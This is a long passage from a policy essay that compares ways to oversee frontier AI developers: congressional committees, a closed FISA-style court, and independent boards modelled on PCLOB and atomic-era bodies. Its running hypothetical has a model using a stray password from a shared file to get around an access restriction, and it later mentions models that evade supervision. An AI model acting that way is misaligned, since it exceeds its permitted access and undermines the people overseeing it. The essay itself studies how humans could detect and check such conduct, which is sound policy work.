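The threat of a legislative veto backed the atomic committee's waiting periods. Statutes with such a veto let an agency act unless Congress, or sometimes one chamber or committee, objected by resolution. The Supreme Court struck down the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration authorities had allowed Jagdish Chadha to remain in the country after he overstayed a student visa, but the House voted on its own to have him deported. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. A committee resolution ordering a developer to stop using a model would meet neither requirement.

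Congress cannot give executive power to an office it controls. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a budget law under which the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, specified spending cuts that the president then had to make. Congress could remove the Comptroller General, so the Court ruled that he could not exercise executive power. By the same reasoning, a technical office that answers to Congress could examine a model and report its findings, but it could not order the developer to switch the model off.

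Committees also have less direct means of influence. The U.S. Code bars intelligence agencies from spending money on an activity that Congress has refused to fund. Congress could also forbid agencies to buy from a developer that refuses to share its logs, which would worry a company with large government contracts. Senators can hold up a nominee until the administration acts. *9/11 Commission Recommendations* suggests that Congress can recover some of its lost veto power through the written instructions that accompany spending bills.

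Waiting periods also remain lawful if they only give Congress time to pass a statute. Congress could, for example, require a developer to notify a committee before letting a model start training runs unsupervised, and then to wait 30 days. That requirement would itself be law, so the committee would not need any power to order the company to stop. Thirty days would give Congress little time to pass a statute, though the wait would be a long interruption for a company that changes its models daily.

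### O'Keefe's approval rule

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes a different use of ordinary legislation, in which Congress would ban AI from certain sensitive government work and then permit particular systems by statute. The proposal covers only the executive branch's use of AI, not how companies develop or use their own models.

O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants limit a president's power because they can refuse illegal orders. An obedient AI system could replace whole departments of them. The Senate already confirms department heads, so O'Keefe thinks Congress should take as much interest in a system that does most of a department's work. Legislators cannot write rules in advance for every design choice, but they can question claims about a particular system, much as they question a nominee.

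Congress would first name the "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To use AI in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards, who could operate it and what changes they could make. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would vote on a law permitting that deployment. Officials who willfully used AI in these areas without such a law could face civil and criminal penalties, as could companies that willfully helped them. Congress would exempt narrow AI tools that pose little risk to liberty, along with testing and development.

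For technical help, O'Keefe would create a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), partly to replace the defunct Office of Technology Assessment. It would have majority staff, minority staff and some shared nonpartisan experts. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be firmly protected. Staff with security clearances would examine classified systems on secure computers. They could run their own tests but would rely heavily on other people's, so much of their work would be checking whether those tests were sound. O'Keefe does not want Congress to depend on CAISI, because it belongs to the executive branch, which Congress would be overseeing.

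The obvious objection is that Congress can barely pass routine bills. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable worry but argues that automating the executive without stronger congressional oversight would be disastrous. Detailed congressional control of the executive has precedent, since early Congresses fixed the number of troops and even their daily rations. O'Keefe also concedes that an expert office would probably not get Congress to act by itself. The argument explains why Congress should act but does little to show that it would. A better defense is that, under the rule, the ban stays in place if Congress deadlocks, so a president who wants the system has to bargain.

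The same rule would work differently if applied to developers. The exemption for testing and development would cover much of the internal use that worries people, so Congress would have to narrow it sharply. A deadlock would then stop a private company's research, whereas under O'Keefe's plan it only denies the government a new tool. Companies would sue, and a refusal aimed at one of them might look like punishment by legislation, which the Constitution forbids. Congress also could not pass a law each time a model changed, so it would have to set general limits and leave individual decisions to an agency. CAIRO would be easier to apply to developers, since its staff could study a developer's logs as readily as an agency's test results if a statute or subpoena gave them access.

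### The pending bills and the new Congress

The legislators behind the three leading frontier AI bills propose to delegate oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department run an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to test the models.

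The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, goes furthest in overseeing companies' internal development. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

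None of the three would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft reported in September would have overridden them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

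The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. From January they will choose the committee chairs and control subpoenas while a Republican president runs the agencies. Congressional oversight tends to be most energetic when power is divided this way. Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, where Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado estimated that Democrats will likely hold up to 56 seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

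Several senators want a new committee. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper's letter suggested a committee with "power and resources" and asked the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee and mandatory independent evaluations (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which is mainly about AI in national security agencies, also proposes a joint committee, with permanent staff because thin staffing and limited expertise already hamper Congress.

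The Senate could create a select committee by its own resolution in January, without the House or the president. The committee could hold hearings and, if the resolution allowed, issue subpoenas, but the resolution could not require developers to report anything. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a right to information because a statute granted it, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Atomic Energy Commission might have ignored a resolution. A select committee would therefore have to learn of a problem from someone else before it could investigate.

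### The password in a closed hearing

In the invented case, that person is probably one of the two dissenting members of the safety team. No federal law requires the developer to tell Congress about the stray password. Suppose one of the dissenters calls the staff of a new Senate committee. The chair asks the company for the logs and the written dissent, receives a summary, and subpoenas the originals. The engineer who found the incident testifies under oath in closed session, followed by the two dissenters and the manager who overruled them. Members can also ask the NSA for the classified test of the earlier model.

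A hearing of this kind is a good way to learn how the company made its decision. Senators are used to questioning people who disagree, and members of both parties would hear the answers. But the senators could not learn from testimony whether the model would do the same thing again. They would need CAIRO, if it existed, or help from CAISI to find that out.

The committee could then ask the company to pause, and a developer expecting new legislation might well agree. The committee could also press the FTC or the Commerce Department to act and demand an explanation if they did not. A senator could disclose the incident in a floor speech, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say there. The company's rivals would hear the speech too, however. The research could continue meanwhile unless the company chose to stop.

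If Congress had already passed a reporting law with a 30-day wait, the developer itself would have had to report the incident and suspend the model's access to the affected machines. The committee could have held its hearing during the pause. On the thirty-first day, the developer could have restored access unless both chambers had passed a bill and the president had signed it.

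## The case for a closed court

A congressional committee can only ask a developer to stop using a model, but a judge can order it to stop and punish people who disobey. Federal judges hold office for life and Congress cannot cut their pay, so a president who dislikes a ruling has little to threaten them with. Judges also explain their important decisions in writing, and those explanations guide judges in later, similar cases.

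Courts also protect companies. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after they disagreed about how the military could use the company's Claude models. In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, which she wrote "appear designed to punish Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026). In August she ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). An agency that answers to the president could hardly have protected Anthropic in this way.

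A closed court might also have settled the dispute over the Commerce Department's June order, which barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The administration said a trusted partner had found how to bypass the safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models shared.

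The government published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that an Anthropic customer sued to cancel the order. In a closed court, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence, and Anthropic could have responded to it, without either publishing the technique.

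### How the FISA court works

The Chief Justice of the United States picks the FISA court's 11 members from among sitting federal district judges. They serve for up to seven years, taking turns on duty in Washington while continuing to hear ordinary cases at home.

When the FBI wants to wiretap a suspected spy, Justice Department lawyers write an application for the Attorney General to approve. The court's rules require them to submit a draft at least seven days before they want a decision, although the law lets surveillance start first in an emergency. Legal advisers on the court's permanent staff read the draft, question the department and often send it back for more facts. The judge then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is likely to use the phone or account to be monitored. The target does not know about the application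 and has no lawyer in the proceeding.

Since 2015 the court has had to appoint an amicus when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains that the federal courts must report each year how often judges made that finding and whom they appointed.

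If the judge refuses an application, the government can appeal to a three-judge Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court. A target who does not know about an order cannot appeal it, but a company that receives one can challenge it. The government sometimes loses on appeal. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures for searching some surveillance data did not comply with the law, and the Court of Review largely agreed in 2019. The government declassified both opinions that October, and *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) described them for the public.

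The court also approves whole programs. Section 702 of the surveillance act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. The judges review categories of collection, such as counterterrorism or cybersecurity, and the rules for choosing targets and searching the results. One yearly approval can cover hundreds of thousands of targets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) reports that the court has never rejected one of these certifications outright, and describes the proceedings as one-sided. That description is somewhat out of date, since PCLOB staff reported in April 2026 that an amicus must now take part in every yearly review. The court has also refused approval in part. In 2011 Judge John Bates held that the NSA's handling of some communications was unconstitutional, and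 the agency changed its procedures.

A court's yearly approval can outlast the law that authorizes it. The court renewed the Section 702 surveillance program in March 2026, which the public learned from three unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026). Congress then let the law lapse on June 12. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) explained that surveillance could still continue until March 2027 under the court's approval. If Congress copied this arrangement for AI, a developer might keep a secret permission after legislators had decided not to renew the law behind it.

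### Is it a rubber stamp?

At a privacy conference in March 2026, Judge James Boasberg rejected the long-standing criticism that the FISA court is a rubber stamp for the intelligence agencies. He served on the court from 2014 to 2021, for part of that time as presiding judge. According to MLex (2026), he said that judges require changes to about 20 percent of applications. They ask, for example, how the government knows that the target will use a certain computer and that his wife will not. Boasberg also said that the court publishes so little because a judge who finds probable cause to watch a suspected spy just signs the order, and written opinions mostly concern whole programs.

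The figures for 2025 support him. The Justice Department (2026) reported that the court received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The judges changed or refused 39 percent, about twice the share Boasberg mentioned. But critics can also cite the report, because the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and modified only eight of them.

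These counts differ because the Administrative Office starts counting at the draft stage. It includes drafts the government changed after the court raised concerns and drafts it withdrew on learning that the court would refuse them. By the time the government files a final application, it has usually fixed or dropped whatever the judge would have rejected. The near-perfect approval rate is therefore poor evidence that the court is a rubber stamp.

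Counting drafts doesn't show that the judges decide well, either. A modification might narrow an order drastically or only correct a detail, and the statistics count both the same way. A high approval rate could mean that judges are timid or that applicants are careful. Judges in ordinary criminal cases also approve nearly every wiretap request. And a judge can demand many changes and still approve an application that leaves out a crucial fact, as FISA judges have done. To find such failures, someone has to compare applications with the investigators' files, which the judges do not normally see. The public would learn just as little from an AI court's approval rate unless someone compared the filings with the developers' logs.

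### What an AI court would decide

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a closed AI court. The nearest proposals have other purposes. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an "AI Court" that would publish precedents about the values AI systems should follow. A Lawfare article describes a hypothetical "internal supreme court" inside an AI company that would interpret the rules for its models. Thomson Reuters suggests learning from specialized tribunals such as the U.S. Tax Court. Anyone designing a closed court for AI would have to base most of the design on related laws.

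Congress would have to decide whether developers or the government must apply to the court. If developers had to ask permission before each risky use of a model, the court would act as a licensing office, and the developer would select most of the facts the court saw. If the government had to apply for an order against a developer, research could continue until the government proved its case. This second approach is closer to what judges normally do, but it works only if the government already suspects a problem.

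The request most familiar to a judge would be for access to a developer's files and machines. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant to search a workplace if the owner refuses entry. They can get one without evidence of a particular violation if they are following a neutral inspection plan. A closed court could similarly authorize CAISI's engineers to copy a developer's logs or test an unreleased model, and keep them from taking secrets they do not need.

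Orders restricting a model would be more contentious. Under the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model's development, deployment or internal use when there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Only the federal district court in Washington could review the order, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). Those judges would rule after the agency had acted, while a closed court on the FISA model would rule before an order took effect, except in an emergency.

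That bill relies on an ordinary court, which is reasonable because judges already seal trade secrets and have procedures for handling classified evidence. A special court would be worth creating only if it heard enough cases for its judges and staff to learn the subject.

The evidence would include logs, test results and testimony from the developer's staff. The court might also require a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers might eventually have to submit one before training a frontier model. This safety case would cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, the company's information security and its plans for testing. The judge could appoint an independent expert to repeat the important tests.

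The developer would usually be a much better opponent than anyone who appears in the FISA court. The government cannot warn a suspected spy about a wiretap, but a developer already knows about its own model and could send engineers to dispute the government's account. The public would be less protected, because a government that wanted the model might never apply to the court. Congress could create a public advocate with its own engineers and the right to start a case and appeal. FISA amici have neither right and take part when the court appoints them. An advocate would also need a clearance. Law360 reports that a Trump administration attorney told appeals judges that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance for any reason.

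### No agreed standard for "safe enough"

The main difficulty is the legal standard. A FISA judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that someone is working for a foreign power. That is a question of fact, and courts have applied the probable cause standard for two centuries. A judge overseeing AI would have to decide whether a company's use of a model was safe enough, and there is no agreement on what level of safety is enough.

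Suppose a statute banned internal uses that posed "an unacceptable risk of catastrophe". The government's expert might estimate the chance of a disaster within a year at one in 50, and the company's expert at one in 10,000. The judge would have no long record of accidents to help choose between them. If both experts agreed on one in 1,000, the judge would still have to decide whether faster research justified that risk. That is a political choice, and a judge who made it in secret could not explain it to voters or lose office over it.

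The nuclear industry uses safety cases too, but its regulators have decades of operating data and numerical safety goals. AI regulators have much less to work with. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government would refuse every request to release a model until some specification gave it confidence that models were safe. Rozenshtein called the June letter to Anthropic "standardless" and wanted Congress to write meaningful standards and define a process. A court could provide the process without Congress deciding what counts as safe, but its judges would then have to invent the standard.

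Supporters of a court could reply that judges have made vague words precise before. "Reasonable care" in accident law got its meaning from many thousands of cases, but those cases were mostly public, and the accidents showed which precautions would have helped. A closed court might hear a dozen AI cases a year, about models that developers replace within months, and hardly anyone outside could criticize its reasoning. Precedent would therefore develop slowly and might be out of date by the time it was set.

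A better solution is to give judges narrower questions. Congress could require a company to keep certain logs, have a person approve certain steps and obtain an independent test by a deadline. A judge could then decide whether the company had complied. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends something similar for agencies that use AI to make decisions. It argues that courts are expert in procedure, and that technically sophisticated audits could present the substance of those decisions in a form courts can handle. Judges could review audits of developers in the same way, but whoever wrote the audit criteria would decide what counts as safe.

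### Judges decide cases and do not run programs

The Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies", which generally means disputes about the legal rights of particular parties. Judges have defended this limit since 1792, when several refused to decide veterans' pension claims under a law that let the Secretary of War and Congress revise their rulings. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a panel of judges to appoint an independent prosecutor but read the law narrowly, so that the panel could not supervise the investigation.

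Courts have accepted the FISA court largely because its individual orders resemble search warrants, which ordinary judges also grant after hearing only from the government. An order to inspect an AI company would also resemble a search warrant, but a contested request to restrict a model would be an ordinary lawsuit with secret evidence.

Continuous oversight fits a court much less well. Because internal models change so often, a useful overseer would receive regular reports and tighten or loosen conditions as the work went on. The FISA court's closest equivalent is its yearly approval under Section 702, which is also the part of its work that least resembles deciding a case. A judge can supervise a company for years to enforce a judgment, as Judge Harold Greene did after the breakup of AT&T. But that supervision grew out of a lawsuit, and a judge cannot start a lawsuit when a developer's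 quarterly summary looks odd.

Congress could avoid this limit by creating a tribunal outside the judicial branch, as it did with the Tax Court. Such a tribunal could have broader duties, including licensing, but its members would lack the life tenure that makes judges attractive as overseers. Tax Court judges serve 15-year terms, and the president can remove them for causes such as neglect of duty.

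### Prior restraint

Judges may have a role in overseeing AI research even if Congress gives the main job to someone else, because limits on publishing that research may raise First Amendment questions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They conclude that a law classifying AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of a rule requiring approval before release, which they call an "administrative" prior restraint.

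The few precedents are weak. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who objected to needing a license to publish encryption code, but the court later withdrew the opinion.

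An order to keep a model from starting training runs has less to do with speech than either of these, because it limits what a machine does and leaves researchers free to write about it. It would probably be more likely to survive a legal challenge than an order against publishing a paper. A developer could still argue that writing and testing code is a form of expression, and some judges might agree, especially if the order also stopped researchers from sharing their results.

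If a court accepted that argument, the overseer would need quick access to a judge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case, and allowed only a brief ban in the meantime. Later rulings relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on the content of speech, so the requirements might not fully apply to AI. But an agency or expert board that halts research should still be ready to defend its order before a judge within days or weeks. Congress could prepare by naming the court, setting a deadline for its decision and making sure the court's staff have clearances.

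### The password before a judge

A court would not learn about the stray password until somebody filed a request. The developer has no reason to file one, and the two dissenting members of the safety team could do so only if Congress had given employees that right. Suppose they go to CAISI, and its lawyers send the closed court a draft request for the written dissent and six months of logs. One of the court's legal advisers asks why the lawyers need so much for an event that lasted an afternoon. They reduce the request to six weeks of logs, and the judge signs it.

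CAISI's engineers then find two similar events in the logs, and the government asks the judge to keep the model off the shared machines. The company's lawyers reply that the model touched nothing outside the company and that a pause would set the company back by weeks. An amicus with an engineering background explains that canceling one password does not stop the model from looking for another. The evidence also includes the result of the classified test of the earlier model, which the company can answer only through a lawyer with a clearance.

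The ruling depends on what Congress wrote. If the law required a developer to suspend a model's access whenever the model got around a restriction, and to restore it only after an independent tester had examined the model, the judge would only have to decide whether using a password from a shared file counted as getting around a restriction. Either side could appeal, and the written ruling would guide other developers if the court published even a summary.

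If the law merely prohibited unacceptable risks, the judge would have to decide whether to believe the government's engineers or the company's. The judge would be tempted to compromise, perhaps by imposing the same limits an agency might have set until a new test was done. That might be sensible, but it would depend on one judge's view of what was safe enough. The company could return a month later with a retrained model and argue that the order no longer fitted it.

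## The case for an independent board

The members of an expert board could know the technology before they started, while a judge on a closed AI court would have to learn it from the two sides in each case. Congress can write the qualifications into law, divide the seats between the political parties and set terms longer than a president's. Senators fit oversight in between votes and campaigns, and an agency may want to use the models it is checking, but a board could study one subject for a year and then publish as much as secrecy allows.

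Some American boards only give advice, while others can forbid an activity. PCLOB, the usual model for an AI board, only gives advice.

### How PCLOB works

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) began inside the White House, whose staff rewrote parts of its first report. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. Under *42 USC 2000ee*, the president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. They serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president must choose them for their qualifications and consult the other party's leaders before appointing someone from outside the president's own party. Only the chair works full time. The board needs three members for a quorum, which it lost when President Trump dismissed its Democratic members in January 2025.

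The board can see any executive branch record it needs, including classified files, except those on covert action. If an official unreasonably refuses, the board complains to the head of the agency, who must provide the material.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has much less power over private companies than over federal agencies. A majority of its members can ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena, who then has 30 days to issue it or explain in writing why not. In 2007, Congress considered giving the board its own subpoena power and decided against it, according to the trial judge's opinion filed with the D.C. Circuit's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). This limit matters little when the board is studying the NSA, but an AI board with the same powers would need the Attorney General's help to get any document a developer did not volunteer.

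No agency has to follow the board's recommendations, so its influence depends largely on publicity. The statute requires the board's reports to be unclassified "to the greatest extent possible," to include the views of members who disagree, and to list any proposal the government carried out against the board's advice.

### The 2014 reports

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. A week later 13 senators from both parties asked the board to investigate and write a public report.

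The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how board members received classified briefings from five agencies, read secret FISA court opinions and watched the NSA demonstrate the program. They also held a public workshop and a public hearing, where former FISA judges, technologists and critics of the program spoke. Intelligence officials checked parts of the draft for factual errors, but nobody outside the board reviewed its conclusions, and the classification review did not change them.

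The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the government's phone records program was not authorized by Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government had relied on. The board noted in a later report that the FISA court had accepted the government's reading of the law since 2006. A majority of three members also found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States, and recommended ending the program. The two Republican members dissented, so dividing the seats between the parties did not prevent a party-line vote.

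The government did end the program. In May 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the statute did not allow it, and in June Congress passed an act that banned bulk collection of phone records and created the FISA court's panel of amici. The board had earlier proposed that judges hear from a "Special Advocate" in some cases. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the NSA later halted the narrower program that replaced bulk collection, after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and its problems with compliance and data.

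The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's second study, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), was more favorable to the government than its first. The board found the program valuable and its core lawful, and saw no evidence of intentional abuse. It warned that some practices came close to the constitutional limit, including the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target. The NSA stopped that practice in 2017, after admitting that its analysts had broken the rules for searching such messages. The board also persuaded the agencies to declassify many facts about the program. Its willingness to defend this program probably made its criticism of the other more credible.

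The board's effect on the reform is hard to measure. President Obama had a near-final draft of its conclusions on phone records by early January 2014 and announced later that month that he would end the program in its existing form, but he was also under pressure from the press, Congress and a separate review group. The board's distinctive contribution was a detailed public argument that the program was illegal, made by people who had read the secret files, 16 months before the appeals court's ruling.

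However, the public did not learn about the phone-records program from the board. The board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, while the NSA collected the records every day. Its chairman took office only days before the first leaked document appeared.

### A PCLOB for national security AI

Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey propose a similar authority for the government's own use of AI in *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published in Just Security. They wrote during the Biden administration, when new federal rules required agencies to notify people their AI systems had harmed but exempted national security systems. Congress could fill that gap by expanding the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) or creating a new body.

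Patel and Toomey admire the independence of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) but find it far too small. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, while the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who oversees a single department, had $214.9 million. By their count, PCLOB had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs since its creation, along with four follow-up assessments. Only one member had served a full six years. They suspect that part-time work, with a cap on paid days, contributed to the turnover and the slow pace.

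The proposed authority would have full-time members, some with expertise in machine learning, and could form a committee of outside technical advisers. It could offer higher pay to attract engineers. It would have access to training data, test results and models. It would review a system from the first decision to use it through later changes, and could recommend that an agency stop using it.

A board also needs a way to learn what to look at. Under the proposal, each agency would name a senior official to tell the authority about every existing or proposed national security AI system. A similar rule for developers would require a company to tell the board whenever it began using a new model internally or gave a model new powers. Without such a rule, an AI board would depend on leaks, as PCLOB did with the phone records.

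The proposal would need other changes before it could cover developers. The authority would still get documents from companies through the Attorney General. Patel and Toomey consider access to these documents important because outside firms build many of the systems. Publishing findings would also be harder. PCLOB negotiates with the government over what to declassify, and one of its members criticized it for not seeking to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA search tool. An AI board would argue with companies over trade secrets, and federal officials commit a crime if they disclose those without legal authority. Congress would have to authorize the board to publish its conclusions even if the developer objected, and would probably have to let the board decide which technical details to leave out.

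### Scientists against the hydrogen bomb

Excellent advisers with full access to secrets can still have their advice rejected. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, whom the president appointed for six-year terms. *A Report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952), written by the members themselves, describes their job as advising on "scientific and technical matters". The committee's first chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

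In the autumn of 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". Eight members met on October 29 and 30. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the commission's intelligence staff, among others.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) began with the physics of the hydrogen bomb. An ordinary atomic bomb would have to ignite the fuel, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once it worked, adding cheap fuel could make it as large as a ship could carry.

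No member supported a high-priority program. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because they thought its dangers to humanity outweighed any military advantage. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to make the renunciation depend on the Soviet response. The members did not object to nuclear weapons as such, and the same report urged the commission to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

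The commission's chairman, Lilienthal, passed the advice to President Truman in a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Three of the five commissioners also opposed building the bomb at that time. Lilienthal acknowledged that the decision was the president's and warned that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was preparing to press for the bomb. Truman had a special committee of the National Security Council study the question.

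In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced on January 31, 1950, that work on the weapon would continue. In a letter to Lilienthal that day (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950), he told the commission to find out whether the bomb was feasible and ordered officials to release nothing more about it without his approval.

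The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, well within the committee's five-year estimate. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. Others point out that Soviet scientists were already working on their own hydrogen bomb and might have continued even if the United States had renounced the weapon.

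Truman's decision was consistent with the committee's scientific advice that the bomb would probably work. The committee's main objections were moral and diplomatic, and knowing physics did not make its members better than an elected president at predicting Soviet behavior. An AI board would face the same difficulty. Its engineers might establish that a model sometimes evades supervision, but their expertise would not settle whether the country should accept that risk to stay ahead of China.

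Secrecy weakened the committee further. It had recommended declassifying enough about the bomb for the government to explain its policy in public, but the committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s. When Truman rejected the advice, the members could not take their argument to voters or to most of Congress. PCLOB also had no authority over the NSA, but judges, legislators and reporters could read its 2014 reports and use them. An advisory board that cannot publish can influence only the officials it advises, and they can ignore it.

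Advisers can also suffer for their advice. In 1954, at a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, a government lawyer cross-examined him about the committee's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed some of the questions, including one about the statement that a super bomb "should never be produced". Oppenheimer lost his clearance. The commission did not give the hydrogen bomb as its reason, but later advisers had reason to be careful about what they put in writing.

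### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a civilian board of technical experts with authority, under an act of Congress, to permit or forbid the most important steps in a government project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The paper assumes that the US government has taken over AGI development and put it in a single project, but takes no position on whether the government should do so.

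The project's engineers would have to stop and present a safety case to the board before training a model, between the main stages of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. If they could not make a convincing case, the work would not continue. Approval would take a supermajority of the board, while a simple majority could settle less risky questions, such as a change in reporting rules. The board could also approve internal use for some purposes and not others.

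Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could also halt a training run between checkpoints, through one designated colleague. The staff member might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior executive official within several more hours, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. The president could order a halt but could not force the project past a checkpoint.

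Hastings-Woodhouse compares this board with three earlier bodies. The Interim Committee of 1945 advised the president on atomic energy, and its panel of four physicists had no vote. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants, has more influence because the Energy Department must give it access and respond to its recommendations, although the department may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a reactor a license, and it has nearly 3,000 employees to help it do so. A board of five experts would also need staff to regulate an industry.

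A board modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board would be an attractive compromise for AI. A developer would have to give the board access and answer each recommendation by a deadline, but it could refuse a recommendation if it gave reasons. The board would have more power than the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and would attract fewer lawsuits than one with a veto. It would work best if the answers were public, since a company that can refuse in private risks little by refusing.

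Choosing the members would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a long record of publications in machine learning does not make someone an expert on catastrophic risk, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of some basic ideas about it. She would choose people who understand those risks and are independent of the developers, such as people from METR. But the same survey found that respondents who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. A board selected for that knowledge might therefore be more cautious than one selected for its research record, and the appointment rules could decide many cases in advance. Balancing the board by party would not solve this, because experts' disagreements about AI risk do not follow party lines.

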